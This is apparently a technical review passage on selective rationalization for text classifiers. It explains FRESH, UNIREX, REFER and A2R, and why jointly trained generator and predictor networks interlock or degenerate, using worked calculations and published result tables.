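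Their own proposal reverses the order. A predictor makes a decision from the full text, a selector then picks a passage, and the same predictor must reach the same decision from that passage alone. Because the selector can't influence the original decision, encoding the answer in its selection serves no purpose. But since the predictor has read the full text, the method no longer guarantees that the unselected text played no part in the decision. The passage is enough to support the decision, but other text may have mattered as much or more.

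Zheng and colleagues disagree with this order. They want the selector to gather evidence without bias before any decision is made, and they argue that people can confirm this only if they understand how the selector works. To show why looking at the output isn't enough, they imagine a selector with a hidden classifier that picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the classifier's prediction. Every rationale would look sensible. A single network could learn to imitate this selector, so there would be no separate classifier to find.

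### What a rationale still supports

Defenders of select-predict models can answer that the guarantee covers only what reaches the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this, and it holds even when the selector encodes the answer in its choice of tokens. If the rationale is a comma, the predictor did decide from a comma, and a reader who sees this learns something true and rather alarming about the model.

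Readers tend to conclude more from the guarantee than it supports. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder in which an imagined model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts a positive label. A reader can conclude that the predictor received only "nice", but not that the complaint about the price had no effect, since it may have influenced the generator as "Iran" did in the film review. The reader also can't conclude that "nice" is good evidence for the label. The word may predict the label only because this generator selects it after finding the review to be positive.

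An evaluator trained on random masks can separately test how informative the selected words are. It has not learned the generator's selection patterns, so its prediction from "nice" roughly reflects how much the word itself indicates about the label. If the evaluator is much less accurate than the model's own predictor across many reviews, as in the single-pixel case (11.4 percent against 96.0), the generator's choice of words is encoding the label. A small gap is weaker evidence that it is not, because the gap would also be small if the generator decided that a review was positive and then always selected some positive word to match.

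## Training the two parts separately (2020)

The generator and predictor depend on each other's mistakes only if they learn at the same time. In 2020, Jain and colleagues proposed FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which trains them one after the other. It first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses that classifier to decide which words matter. A new predictor then learns from those words alone. Jain and colleagues wanted to keep the guarantee of the 2016 model without its unstable training and careful tuning.

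### One sentence through all the steps

In an invented example, the ten-word review "the plot drags a little but the acting is superb" has a positive label, and its rationale may contain three words.

The first step trains a classifier g on complete reviews by minimizing −log g(y | X). This is ordinary text classification, so it involves no masks or sampling. Jain and colleagues call g the support model because it is used only to help choose the rationales.

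The second step gives each word an importance score. One option is attention. BERT classifies a text from the vector at one special position, and the attention weights at that position give every word a share. Another option is a gradient score. Suppose the attention scores are:

| the | plot | drags | a | little | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

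The third step turns the scores into a mask. Keeping the three highest-scoring words gives "drags", "acting" and "superb", which are hard to read together and contain evidence for both labels. Keeping the best unbroken span gives "acting is superb", which is easier to read but includes the low-scoring word "is". Its total score is 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the next best span, "the plot drags".

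The optional fourth step trains an extractor to reproduce the masks (here 0000000111) from the text. Without an extractor, the support model has to score each new text. The extractor is much easier to train than the 2016 generator because it has a separate target for every word, whereas the generator had a single loss for the whole mask. If the extractor gives "superb" a probability of 0.6, the gradient for that word's score under the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, regardless of the other nine words. Researchers can also add human-marked rationales to the extractor's targets.

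The last step trains a new predictor f by minimizing −log f(y | M ∘ X), with the mask M held fixed. For this review, the predictor receives "acting is superb" and learns to output "positive". It does not use the support model's weights or prediction. The finished system is a select-predict model like the one from 2016. Its generator is either the extractor or the support model together with its selection rule.

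### Why the importance scores don't have to be faithful

Earlier researchers had questioned whether attention and gradient scores show what a classifier relied on. Jain and colleagues argue that the scores can be arbitrary, because they are used only to pick words and the model that makes the final decision never receives the other words. The rationale is therefore faithful to that decision even if the scores misrepresent the support model.

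Bad scores lead to uninformative rationales and low accuracy, but the predictor still can't use words outside the rationale. With random scores, for example, a predictor trained on three words per review would often have to guess, but a user could still be sure that it had used no other words.

Attention scores sometimes identify influential words no better than chance. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) measured the comprehensiveness of importance scores for BERT classifiers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over several amounts of removed text. For a classifier of musical instrument reviews, removing the words with the highest attention scored 0.26, the same as removing random words. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient raised the score to 0.52. A FRESH model built on the plain attention scores would have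 the same guarantee as one built on the better scores, but its generator would select words with little more influence on the support model than random ones.

The guarantee also has the same limit as before, because the generator still reads the full text. Suppose the scores are gradients for the support model's predicted label. For a mixed review, the generator might select "acting is superb" after a positive prediction and "the plot drags" after a negative one. Each phrase looks like fair evidence, but the support model's prediction has already determined which side of the review the predictor will see. Unlike joint training, FRESH doesn't reward the generator for passing on the answer this way, but it doesn't prevent it either.

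### What separate training gives up

The scores describe the support model, not how the final predictor uses the selected words. In the example, "acting" scored 0.14 and "superb" 0.28, but the predictor might respond only to "superb" or treat the whole phrase as a unit. Users know which words the predictor received, but not how much each one affected the prediction.

Separate training also gives the generator no feedback on whether its selections help the predictor. If the support model gave its highest scores to "the plot drags", the predictor would receive a complaint labelled "positive". The predictor's loss on this review would be high, but that loss would change only the predictor's weights, so the generator would keep selecting the same phrase. Under joint training, the high loss would at least make this selection less likely.

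This matters most when the best words for a model that reads the full text are a poor choice for one that reads only a few words. The support model can give "superb" a high score because it has also read "acting", but a predictor that receives only "superb" has no information about what was superb. Researchers tested this weakness in 2026 by training a generator only on a teacher's selections.

### Accuracy and the spread between seeds

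Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the 2016 model and HardKuma. They used five datasets and a fixed rationale length for each:

| Dataset | Task | Share of text selected |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of single sentences | 20% |
| AgNews | Topic of news articles | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | Findings of medical trials | 10% |
| Movies | Sentiment of long reviews | 30% |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 20% |

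*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* reports each model's mean, lowest and highest macro-averaged F1 across several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. Overall, variants of FRESH scored higher than the jointly trained models.

On a single dataset, the 2016 model's F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the seed. Many of the gains that researchers had reported for new training methods were only a few points, far less than this 34-point range. This does not show that those gains were due to chance, since the datasets and models differed, but one or two runs are clearly weak evidence for this kind of model.

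To test whether the rationales were sufficient for a person, the team also showed readers only the selected text and asked them to guess the label. Readers guessed the label more accurately with rationales from FRESH than with those from the joint model. They also rated unbroken spans as easier to read than scattered words, though the spans included some unimportant words.

These judgments measure plausibility, and they are hard to collect reliably. In a similar later study, *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), five annotators tried to guess a model's prediction on 50 SST sentences from highlighted text. Their agreement was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

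### Did joint training cause the difference?

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the complete FRESH procedure worked better than the joint models they trained. The experiments don't isolate joint training as the cause, because several other things changed too.

The most important difference is that a FRESH generator starts with the judgments of a support model, a classifier that has already learned the task from full texts, while the 2016 generator has no such help. A fairer test would start both models with a generator trained on the same support model's judgments, then continue with joint training in only one of them.

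The fixed rationale length may also have favored FRESH. The 2016 model controls length only through a penalty, so Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the required length at test time. A joint predictor trained on longer rationales then receives shorter ones, whereas the FRESH predictor is trained and tested on the same length.

Architecture and tuning could also have affected the results. The experiments used BERT and trained only its top two layers, which may not suit every method equally. Chrysostomou and Aletras chose an older recurrent network for HardKuma because earlier work had found that it performed as well as BERT variants or better, even after tuning. HardKuma's results with BERT may therefore understate how well it can perform. Jain and colleagues did put effort into tuning the 2016 model, searching 20 sets of hyperparameters.

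Results can vary widely between seeds even without two networks or sampled masks. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) used a single BERT model both to choose a sentence and to predict from it, with a loss that allowed ordinary backpropagation. On MultiRC, the precision of the chosen sentences averaged 34.6 percent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Label accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Adding human rationales to the training reduced the standard deviation of precision to 1.1 points.

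Glockner and colleagues suspect that an unlucky starting point lets the model settle on arbitrary features early. If so, FRESH may be stable mainly because its predictor trains on selections that no longer change. That would still be an advantage of separate training, but reducing gradient noise alone could not then make a joint model equally stable.

### Joint training returns with extra losses

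FRESH did less well in later comparisons on other tasks. UNIREX brought back joint training but let the main classifier read the full text, while an extractor scores the words. Its loss is

L_task + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_plaus

where the α values are weights. The second term rewards the model for doing worse when the top-scoring words are missing, and the third for doing nearly as well when it has only those words. The last term trains the extractor to match human rationales. Chan and colleagues could not send the gradient of the second and third terms through the selection of top-scoring words. Those terms therefore mainly change the classifier to fit the extractor's choices, unless the two share part of their network.

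*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) used an approximate gradient for the selection step so that these losses could also train the extractor. The table compares the methods on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions. Label scores are macro-averaged F1 for e-SNLI and accuracy for CoS-E. The first row in each group is an ordinary classifier with integrated gradients, a method that scores words by averaging gradients at points between a blank input and the real one. UNIREX and REFER used human rationales in training, but the versions of FRESH and the ordinary classifier shown here did not.

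| Dataset | Model | Label score (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 0.414 | 0.308 | 0.379 |
| e-SNLI | FRESH | 72.9 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.537 |
| e-SNLI | UNIREX, separate networks | 90.5 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.775 |
| e-SNLI | REFER | 91.1 | 0.040 | 0.309 | 0.813 |
| CoS-E | Ordinary classifier | 63.6 | 0.378 | 0.216 | 0.483 |
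| CoS-E | FRESH | 24.8 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.394 |
| CoS-E | UNIREX, separate networks | 62.5 | 0.321 | 0.293 | 0.695 |
| CoS-E | REFER | 64.2 | 0.149 | 0.121 | 0.688 |

FRESH loses a lot of accuracy on both tasks because they require the reader to compare pieces of text, and leaving out part of a question or sentence can make the answer impossible to find. Adding human rationales to FRESH doesn't solve this. When Chan and colleagues tried it, the rationale F1 on e-SNLI rose to 0.776, about the same as UNIREX's, but the label score rose only to 73.4.

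FRESH always has a sufficiency of zero because its predictor receives only the rationale, so its confidence can't differ between the rationale and the full text. This complicates the combined scores in both later papers. They rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then average the results. On CoS-E, FRESH gets 0.546 for faithfulness, of which 0.5 comes from sufficiency. On the overall combined score for the same dataset, UNIREX is slightly ahead of REFER (0.813 against 0.808), although REFER's abstract claims a 3 percent improvement over earlier methods.

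Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility conflict more on some tasks than on others. On CoS-E, adding human rationales to a version of REFER trained only for accuracy and faithfulness raised rationale F1 from 0.384 to 0.688 and accuracy by a point, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.280 to 0.121 and sufficiency worsened from zero to 0.149. On e-SNLI, the same change raised rationale F1 from 0.444 to 0.813 without making either faithfulness score much worse. When Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the weights of the losses on CoS-E, they found a slight negative correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

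UNIREX and REFER preserve accuracy by computing the task loss on the full text, so they can't guarantee that the prediction ignores the words outside the rationale. Faithfulness then has to be measured, and training can improve the measurement without improving the choice of words. In one test on SST, Chan and colleagues gave the words random importance scores and trained the classifier with the faithfulness losses. Comprehensiveness was better than for an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients (0.171 against 0.119), but sufficiency was worse (0.327 against 0.258). The classifier had learned to depend more on randomly chosen words, and its accuracy was still 94 percent.

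## How generator and predictor lock each other into a bad selection (2021)

Joint training gives the generator the feedback that FRESH lacks, but *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains how this feedback can keep the generator on a bad selection, a problem Yu and colleagues call interlocking. The predictor learns only from the text that the generator selects, so it predicts poorly from any other text. The loss therefore rises whenever the generator switches to a better selection. The generator then returns to the old selection, which trains the predictor further on the same text.

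They argue that earlier remedies such as the Gumbel-softmax and HardKuma, which reduce gradient noise, leave the problem in place.

### A game with two stable outcomes

As an illustration, suppose every text has two sentences and the generator selects exactly one. Sentence 1 is the better evidence, so the generator should always select it. But after an unlucky start it selects only sentence 2, so the predictor trains only on sentence 2. Yu and colleagues describe this as a game in which both networks receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss.

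| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, but the unlucky start puts the networks at −2. The payoff falls to −10 if only the generator switches to sentence 1, and to −20 if only the predictor switches. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that no player can improve by moving alone. Joint training updates both networks at every step, but it calculates each update as if the other network stayed the same, so it cannot coordinate a switch by both.

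### The trap in numbers

Real generators can select sentence 1 some of the time, a possibility the game leaves out. The following example includes it. The example is an original calculation, not a published result.

There are two equally common labels. Sentence 1 indicates the right label in 95 percent of texts, and sentence 2 does so in 80 percent. A predictor that has trained on sentence 1 should give the indicated label a probability of 0.95. With natural logarithms, its average loss is

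−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199

The same calculation for sentence 2 gives 0.500. If a predictor has never trained on sentence 1 and gives both labels a probability of 0.5, its loss on that sentence is log 2 = 0.693, even though sentence 1 is the better evidence.

Let π be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. If the predictor has trained only on sentence 2, the expected loss is

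0.693π + 0.500(1 − π) = 0.500 + 0.193π

Any increase in π raises the loss, so training lowers π and the generator keeps sentence 2.

This reverses once the predictor's loss on sentence 1 drops below 0.500, which only requires giving the indicated label a probability of about 0.62. The outcome depends on whether the predictor gets that far while the generator still sometimes selects sentence 1. At π = 0.1, the predictor trains on sentence 1 in one text out of ten, and every generator update makes such texts rarer.

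An overtrained predictor may start out confidently wrong about sentence 1 rather than undecided. If it gives the indicated label a probability of only 0.2, its loss on sentence 1 is 1.54, and the generator has a much stronger incentive to avoid the sentence.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, point out a further disadvantage for the generator. The predictor's output changes a little with every training step, but a rounded mask changes only when a score crosses the threshold. The mask can therefore stay the same for many steps, even with a smoothed gradient, while the predictor overfits to it.

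### Why the loss is concave

Yu and colleagues trace interlocking to the shape of the loss. Let πᵢ(X) be the probability that the generator selects sentence i of text X, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on that sentence for a predictor with weights θ. The expected loss is

L(π, θ) = E[Σᵢ πᵢ(X) · ℓᵢ(θ)]

Now suppose that the predictor always trains to its optimum before the generator changes anything. The generator then faces the loss

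L*(π) = min_θ L(π, θ)

Theorem 1 states that L* is concave in π. A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is never below the same mixture of its values at those points. To prove it, take two selection policies π⁽¹⁾ and π⁽²⁾ and mix them:

π̄ = βπ⁽¹⁾ + (1 − β)π⁽²⁾, with β between 0 and 1

Let θ̄ be the best predictor for the mixture. For a fixed predictor, the loss is linear in the selection probabilities, so

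L*(π̄) = L(π̄, θ̄) = βL(π⁽¹⁾, θ̄) + (1 − β)L(π⁽²⁾, θ̄)

On the first policy, θ̄ can't do better than the best predictor for that policy, and the same is true of the second. Therefore

L*(π̄) ≥ βL*(π⁽¹⁾) + (1 − β)L*(π⁽²⁾)

In other words, one predictor that has to handle both policies can at best match two specialists.

The proof makes no assumption about the predictor's architecture, and it uses the exact expected loss, so it doesn't depend on sampling noise. It also works for rationales of several words if π contains the probability of every complete mask. It doesn't apply directly to a generator that selects each word independently, because the probability of a mask is then a product of separate word probabilities.

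Moving downhill on a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, leads to the bottom, but a concave loss is shaped like a hill and has its lowest points at the edges. In the two-sentence case, the edges are "always select sentence 1" and "always select sentence 2", and training that starts on the wrong side of the hill ends at the wrong edge.

### When concavity produces a trap

Concavity allows a second low point but doesn't guarantee one, because a straight line is concave too. In the worked example, suppose the predictor can master both sentences and the selection probability doesn't depend on the text. The best predictor then has a loss of 0.199 on sentence 1 and 0.500 on sentence 2, whatever π is:

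L*(π) = 0.199π + 0.500(1 − π) ≈ 0.500 − 0.30π

This line slopes down towards sentence 1 all the way from π = 0, so L* contains no trap.

A generator at π = 0 would still stay there. For each unit increase in π, the loss with its current predictor rises by 0.193, while L* falls by 0.30. The slopes have opposite signs because L* assumes the predictor has already learned to use sentence 1. The generator is trapped here because its predictor has not yet trained on the alternative, and Theorem 1 isn't needed to explain this.

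Limited capacity can put a trap into L* itself. Suppose the predictor can learn only one of the sentences and has to guess on the other. L* is then the smaller of two lines:

specialist in sentence 1: 0.199π + 0.693(1 − π)

specialist in sentence 2: 0.693π + 0.500(1 − π)

The loss rises from 0.500 at π = 0 to a peak of about 0.55 at π = 0.28, then falls to 0.199 at π = 1. A generator that starts below 0.28 therefore moves the wrong way, toward π = 0, even if the predictor retrains fully after every step. Selections that depend on the text can also bend the loss curve, since two opposite codes may each have a loss near zero while a mixture of them gives the predictor no information.

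A recurrent network with hundreds of units can presumably learn from more than one sentence of a beer review, so interlocking on these reviews seems more likely to come from a lack of training on other sentences than from a lack of capacity. The first experiment deliberately creates this lack of training.

### Starting the predictor on the wrong sentence

In the Beer-Skewed experiment, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. They then added a new generator, which selects one sentence per review, and trained the two together. The labels were high or low ratings for smell or for palate, which is how the beer feels in the mouth. First sentences usually describe the beer's appearance. Annotators marked text relevant to smell there in only 0.5 percent of test reviews, and text relevant to palate in only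 0.2 percent.

The table compares a rebuilt version of the 2016 model with A2R, the remedy that the same paper proposes. All figures are percentages.

| Aspect | Passes on first sentences | 2016 model: accuracy | 2016 model: rationale F1 | 2016 model: first sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: rationale F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
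| Smell | 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Smell | 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 97.0 |

On smell, the 2016 model mostly recovered from 10 passes but not from 20. It never recovered on palate. After 10 passes on palate, it chose a sentence other than the first in over a third of the reviews, but its rationale F1 was only 5.5, so most of those choices were also wrong.

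The worst palate model selected the first sentence of every review and still predicted the palate rating correctly 75.6 percent of the time, because beers that look good tend to feel good in the mouth too. The model had settled on this real but weak evidence, as in the lower right corner of the payoff table. Without the bad start, it reached 83.8 percent.

The experiment confirms that a badly trained predictor can keep the generator stuck on a bad selection. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a predictor, because the researchers created the bad starting point themselves.

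### A misleading clue in the first sentence

The second experiment, Beer-Biased, starts both networks normally and changes the data. Yu and colleagues put a comma or a full stop in front of every training review. Positive reviews got a comma with probability α and a full stop otherwise, and negative reviews got the reverse. A predictor that used only the added mark would therefore be right with probability α.

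They set α to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, all below the accuracy that the genuine evidence allows, so a well-trained model should select the genuine evidence. But the mark is always in the same place and takes only two forms, which makes it easy to learn early.

| Aspect | α | 2016 model: accuracy | 2016 model: rationale F1 | 2016 model: first sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: rationale F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
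|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.7 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Smell | 0.75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Smell | 0.8 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate | 0.7 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Palate | 0.75 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| Palate | 0.8 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

On smell, raising α from 0.75 to 0.8 cut the 2016 model's rationale F1 from 52.3 to 3.4. The share of its selections that were first sentences rose from a quarter to nearly all. One would expect such a sudden change if training has two stable outcomes and the clue determines which one it reaches.

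The failure barely shows in accuracy. In the last row, the 2016 model was right 82.0 percent of the time and A2R 83.6 percent, but their rationale F1 scores were 0.6 and 43.5. A developer who saw only the 1.6-point gap in accuracy would not suspect that the 2016 model almost never selects a sentence about palate.

The accuracy figures call for some caution. The F1 scores come from annotated reviews without the added marks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with marks in the annotated reviews too, the 2016 model's accuracy in the last setting barely changed, at 81.9. A model that depends on the marks ought to do worse without them, so both accuracy figures may come from reviews that contain them. If so, high accuracy would hide the failure only as long as new reviews contained the same marks.

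The marks also affected A2R. When the annotated reviews contained them, its F1 in that setting fell from 43.5 to 38.6, and it selected the first sentence in 35.1 percent of reviews, up from 29.6 percent.

### A2R: a second predictor with soft attention

A2R (attention-to-rationale) has a generator and two predictors. The generator gives every sentence an attention weight, and the weights add up to one. The rationale predictor receives only the text with the highest weights, as in any select-predict model. The attention predictor reads the whole review and combines its internal vectors according to the weights.

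A sentence with a weight of 0.1 still contributes a little to the attention predictor's output, so the predictor can learn to use it. If the sentence is good evidence, increasing its weight lowers the loss. Once it has the largest weight, the hard selection switches to it. Yu and colleagues argue that attention methods can still interlock if they give some sentences a weight of exactly zero, because the predictor doesn't learn to use those sentences.

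Let L_rat and L_att be the prediction losses of the two predictors, and let D measure how far their outputs disagree. Training then has two objectives:

rationale predictor: minimize L_rat + λD

generator and attention predictor: minimize L_att + λD

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the predictors give the same probabilities, and it can be at most log 2, or 0.693. If the attention predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the rationale predictor gives it 0.5, D is 0.14. The main experiments use λ = 1.

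The penalty is there because soft attention alone is a poor guide to a hard selection. Two sentences together usually contain more information than either one, so the attention loss tends to be lowest when both have some weight. The worse sentence can even get the larger weight. Penalizing disagreement discourages the attention predictor from relying on text that the hard selection leaves out.

Yu and colleagues block the rationale predictor's gradient from reaching the generator because the attention gradient is much more stable than one estimated from sampled masks. D therefore influences the generator only through the attention predictor's output. It can pull the attention towards whatever the rationale predictor already uses, but its gradient doesn't show whether a different hard selection would reduce the disagreement. The pull towards a better sentence has to come from L_att, and a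 very large λ could outweigh it.

Only the generator and the rationale predictor remain at test time, so the guarantee that the predictor does not use excluded text holds to the same extent as in the 2016 model.

### The conditions for a convex attention loss

The theoretical case for A2R is that soft attention can have a convex loss. Let α now stand for the attention weights and L*_att(α) for the attention loss after the predictor has trained to its optimum for those weights. Theorem 2 states that L*_att is convex under these conditions:

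1. For every fixed predictor, the loss is strongly convex in α, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ.
2. A predictor trained for weights α′ does almost as well with nearby weights α. Its loss exceeds that of the best predictor for α by at most l/2 times the average squared distance between α and α′.
3. μ is at least as large as l.

In the proof, mixing two sets of attention weights lowers the loss by an amount that depends on μ, and using one predictor instead of two specialists raises it by an amount that depends on l. If μ ≥ l, the reduction is large enough to offset the increase. Hard selection has no such reduction because it averages the predictor's losses, while attention averages the inputs before the predictor uses them.

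The conditions are hard to meet together. To show that the second can be met, Yu and colleagues mention a predictor that always gives the same output, for which l is zero. But that predictor's loss doesn't depend on attention, so it has no curvature and fails the first condition for any positive μ.

A powerful predictor can violate the second condition. In the worked example, a predictor trained on sentence 2 alone has a loss of 0.500. If sentence 1 gets even a tiny weight, a retrained predictor could use both sentences and reach a loss of 0.160, assuming their errors are independent. The gap of 0.34 doesn't shrink as the change in weights shrinks, so no value of l is large enough.

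Theorem 3 covers powerful predictors, assuming that the predictor reaches the lowest possible loss and that no two word vectors point in the same direction. Multiplying a vector by a positive weight changes its length but not its direction, so the predictor can still identify every word. The attention loss is then convex, but in the worked example it is also flat, at 0.160 for every split that gives both sentences some weight. It rises only at the two extremes, to 0.199 and 0.500. The generator therefore can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, but the flat loss doesn't steer it toward sentence 1 either.

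In practice, predictors are neither perfect nor constant, and a sentence with a larger weight is probably easier to learn from. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may be impossible to verify. The theorems also describe weights applied to the input, but the model in the experiments applies them after a recurrent network has read the text. The theorems make A2R a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

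### Results on ordinary reviews

The same team also compared the models on beer reviews without an artificial trap. The table gives rationale F1 for each aspect and accuracy for palate only.

| Model | Appearance F1 | Smell F1 | Palate F1 | Palate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 2016 model with third player | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 83.9 |
| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
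| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 84.0 |

A2R beat the 2016 model by 7.0 points on palate and 4.1 on smell, and tied with it on appearance. (The paper's text reports gains of 7.4 and 4.5, which don't match its table.) A2R's palate score had a standard deviation of 0.5, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Palate accuracy again did not reflect the difference, and HardKuma had the highest accuracy but the lowest F1.

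Yu and colleagues link the gains to interlocking by looking at what the 2016 model selected early in training. For smell and palate, it chose sentences about the beer overall in more than 20 percent of reviews during the first seven passes through the data. For palate, it also chose sentences about smell in more than 20 percent of reviews during the first six passes. They saw no severe case of this on appearance, where A2R made no difference.

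The pattern fits interlocking, but a model that was slow to learn a difficult aspect would also make these mistakes early. A2R differs from the 2016 model in other ways too. Its generator no longer depends on sampled gradients, and its two predictors share the recurrent network that reads the text. The rationale predictor therefore benefits from training on complete reviews, which could make it less dependent on early selections regardless of the shape of the loss. The published comparisons don't separate these effects.

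On the ERASER movie reviews, where the models selected words, A2R scored a rationale F1 of 34.9, compared with 24.1 for the 2016 model. A version of the 2016 model built on BERT had scored 32.2.

A2R did less well when other researchers rebuilt it. *FR* reports that, on beer reviews, a version that selects words beat the 2016 model on smell (63.2 against 58.1) but was well behind on palate (57.4 against 65.5), where A2R had originally gained most. On hotel reviews, it was ahead for service and cleanliness and behind for location. A2R's advantage on ordinary data seems to depend a good deal on the implementation.

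### When soft attention gets stuck too

A2R failed completely in one of the artificial tests. After 20 training passes on first sentences, its palate model selected the first sentence in 97.0 percent of reviews and had a rationale F1 of 0.6, the same as the 2016 model.

Yu and colleagues set λ to zero, so that the generator learned from soft attention alone. According to their theory, this version shouldn't interlock, but it selected the first sentence in 97.3 percent of reviews, with an F1 of 2.2. They conclude that interlocking may not be the cause, and suggest that the predictor's gradients had saturated. Long training can push a network's units to extreme values at which a change in the input hardly changes the output, and the generator then receives almost no signal.

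That may be right, but it defends the theory by narrowing the meaning of interlocking. The predictor had overfitted to one sentence and the generator kept selecting it, which matches the paper's own introduction of the problem. The convexity result applies to a predictor that is fully retrained for each set of weights, and this one was not. Overfitting may have made the interlocking worse. If 20 passes let the predictor memorize many of the first sentences, its training loss on them could have been so low that selecting any other sentence would not have reduced it.

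Escape from this starting point is possible, since *FR* reports an F1 of 52.9 for its own model after the same 20 passes.

Another result fits the theory poorly. If soft attention can't interlock, it should help to let it guide the generator freely at first and enforce agreement later. Yu and colleagues tried this by raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes, but the results were slightly worse in every setting except palate with α = 0.8.

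### Training one network at a time

Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, object that A2R can't guarantee an escape and needs a well-chosen λ. Their own model receives only the overall rating of a beer and extracts five rationales from each review, which should correspond to the five aspects. Training has three stages:

1. Both networks train together on the prediction loss and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss makes rationales for the same aspect similar across reviews and rationales for different aspects dissimilar.
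2. The researchers discard the generator, freeze the predictor and train a new generator on the contrastive loss alone.
3. They freeze the new generator and train the predictor again on both losses.

The second stage needs a different loss. Li and colleagues point out that the frozen predictor would still bias a new generator toward the same selections if it were trained on the old prediction loss, and that the generator would be even less likely to move away from them because the predictor could no longer adapt.

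When the five rationales together covered the whole review, three-stage training raised average rationale F1 from 42.4 to 45.6. With shorter rationales, the average rose from 30.0 to 46.5, and accuracy stayed almost the same. (The paper's table gives 34.4 instead of 30.0, but 34.4 doesn't match the five scores beside it.) Most of that gain came from text about the beer overall, where F1 rose from 26.9 to 68.3, while F1 for taste fell from 33.2 to 27.5.

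The gain was larger with short rationales, possibly because the short three-stage models selected long rationales in their first stage. The predictor therefore trained on the whole review before the generator had to be selective. That would remove the main cause of interlocking in the worked example, with or without a contrastive loss.

Ruggeri and Signorelli object that the networks can still interlock during the first stage, leaving a poor predictor to guide the second. They similarly argue that A2R only reduces the problem. They replace joint gradient training with a genetic search over generators.

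### Interlocking and degeneration

Researchers often use "interlocking" and "degeneration" for the same failures. *FR*, for example, uses the skewed-predictor test to check for degeneration. The terms are more useful when kept distinct. Interlocking describes how training gets stuck, and degeneration describes a model that has settled on meaningless features from which the predictor can still tell the label.

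The palate model that always selected the first sentence had interlocked without degenerating, because a beer's appearance is weak but real evidence about its palate. A generator that signals the label with commas and full stops has degenerated, but it is not necessarily stuck, because there may be no better selection under its training loss. Interlocking and degeneration can also occur together. In an example from *FR*, an untrained generator happens to select a hyphen in negative reviews, the predictor learns to predict "negative" from the hyphen, and training then encourages the generator to keep selecting it.

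A second test in *FR* suggests that the two failures affect accuracy differently. The researchers skewed the generator instead of the predictor by first training it to select or omit a review's first word according to the palate label, so that the choice revealed the label. When this signal matched the label 75.5 percent of the time at the start of joint training, the 2016 model ended with an accuracy of 87.6 percent and a rationale F1 of 8.8, compared with 90.0 percent and 65.5 after a normal start.

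The signal therefore lowered the model's accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas 20 passes on first sentences lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in the earlier experiment. The two teams built their models differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller drop with the signal makes sense because a code can draw on the whole review.

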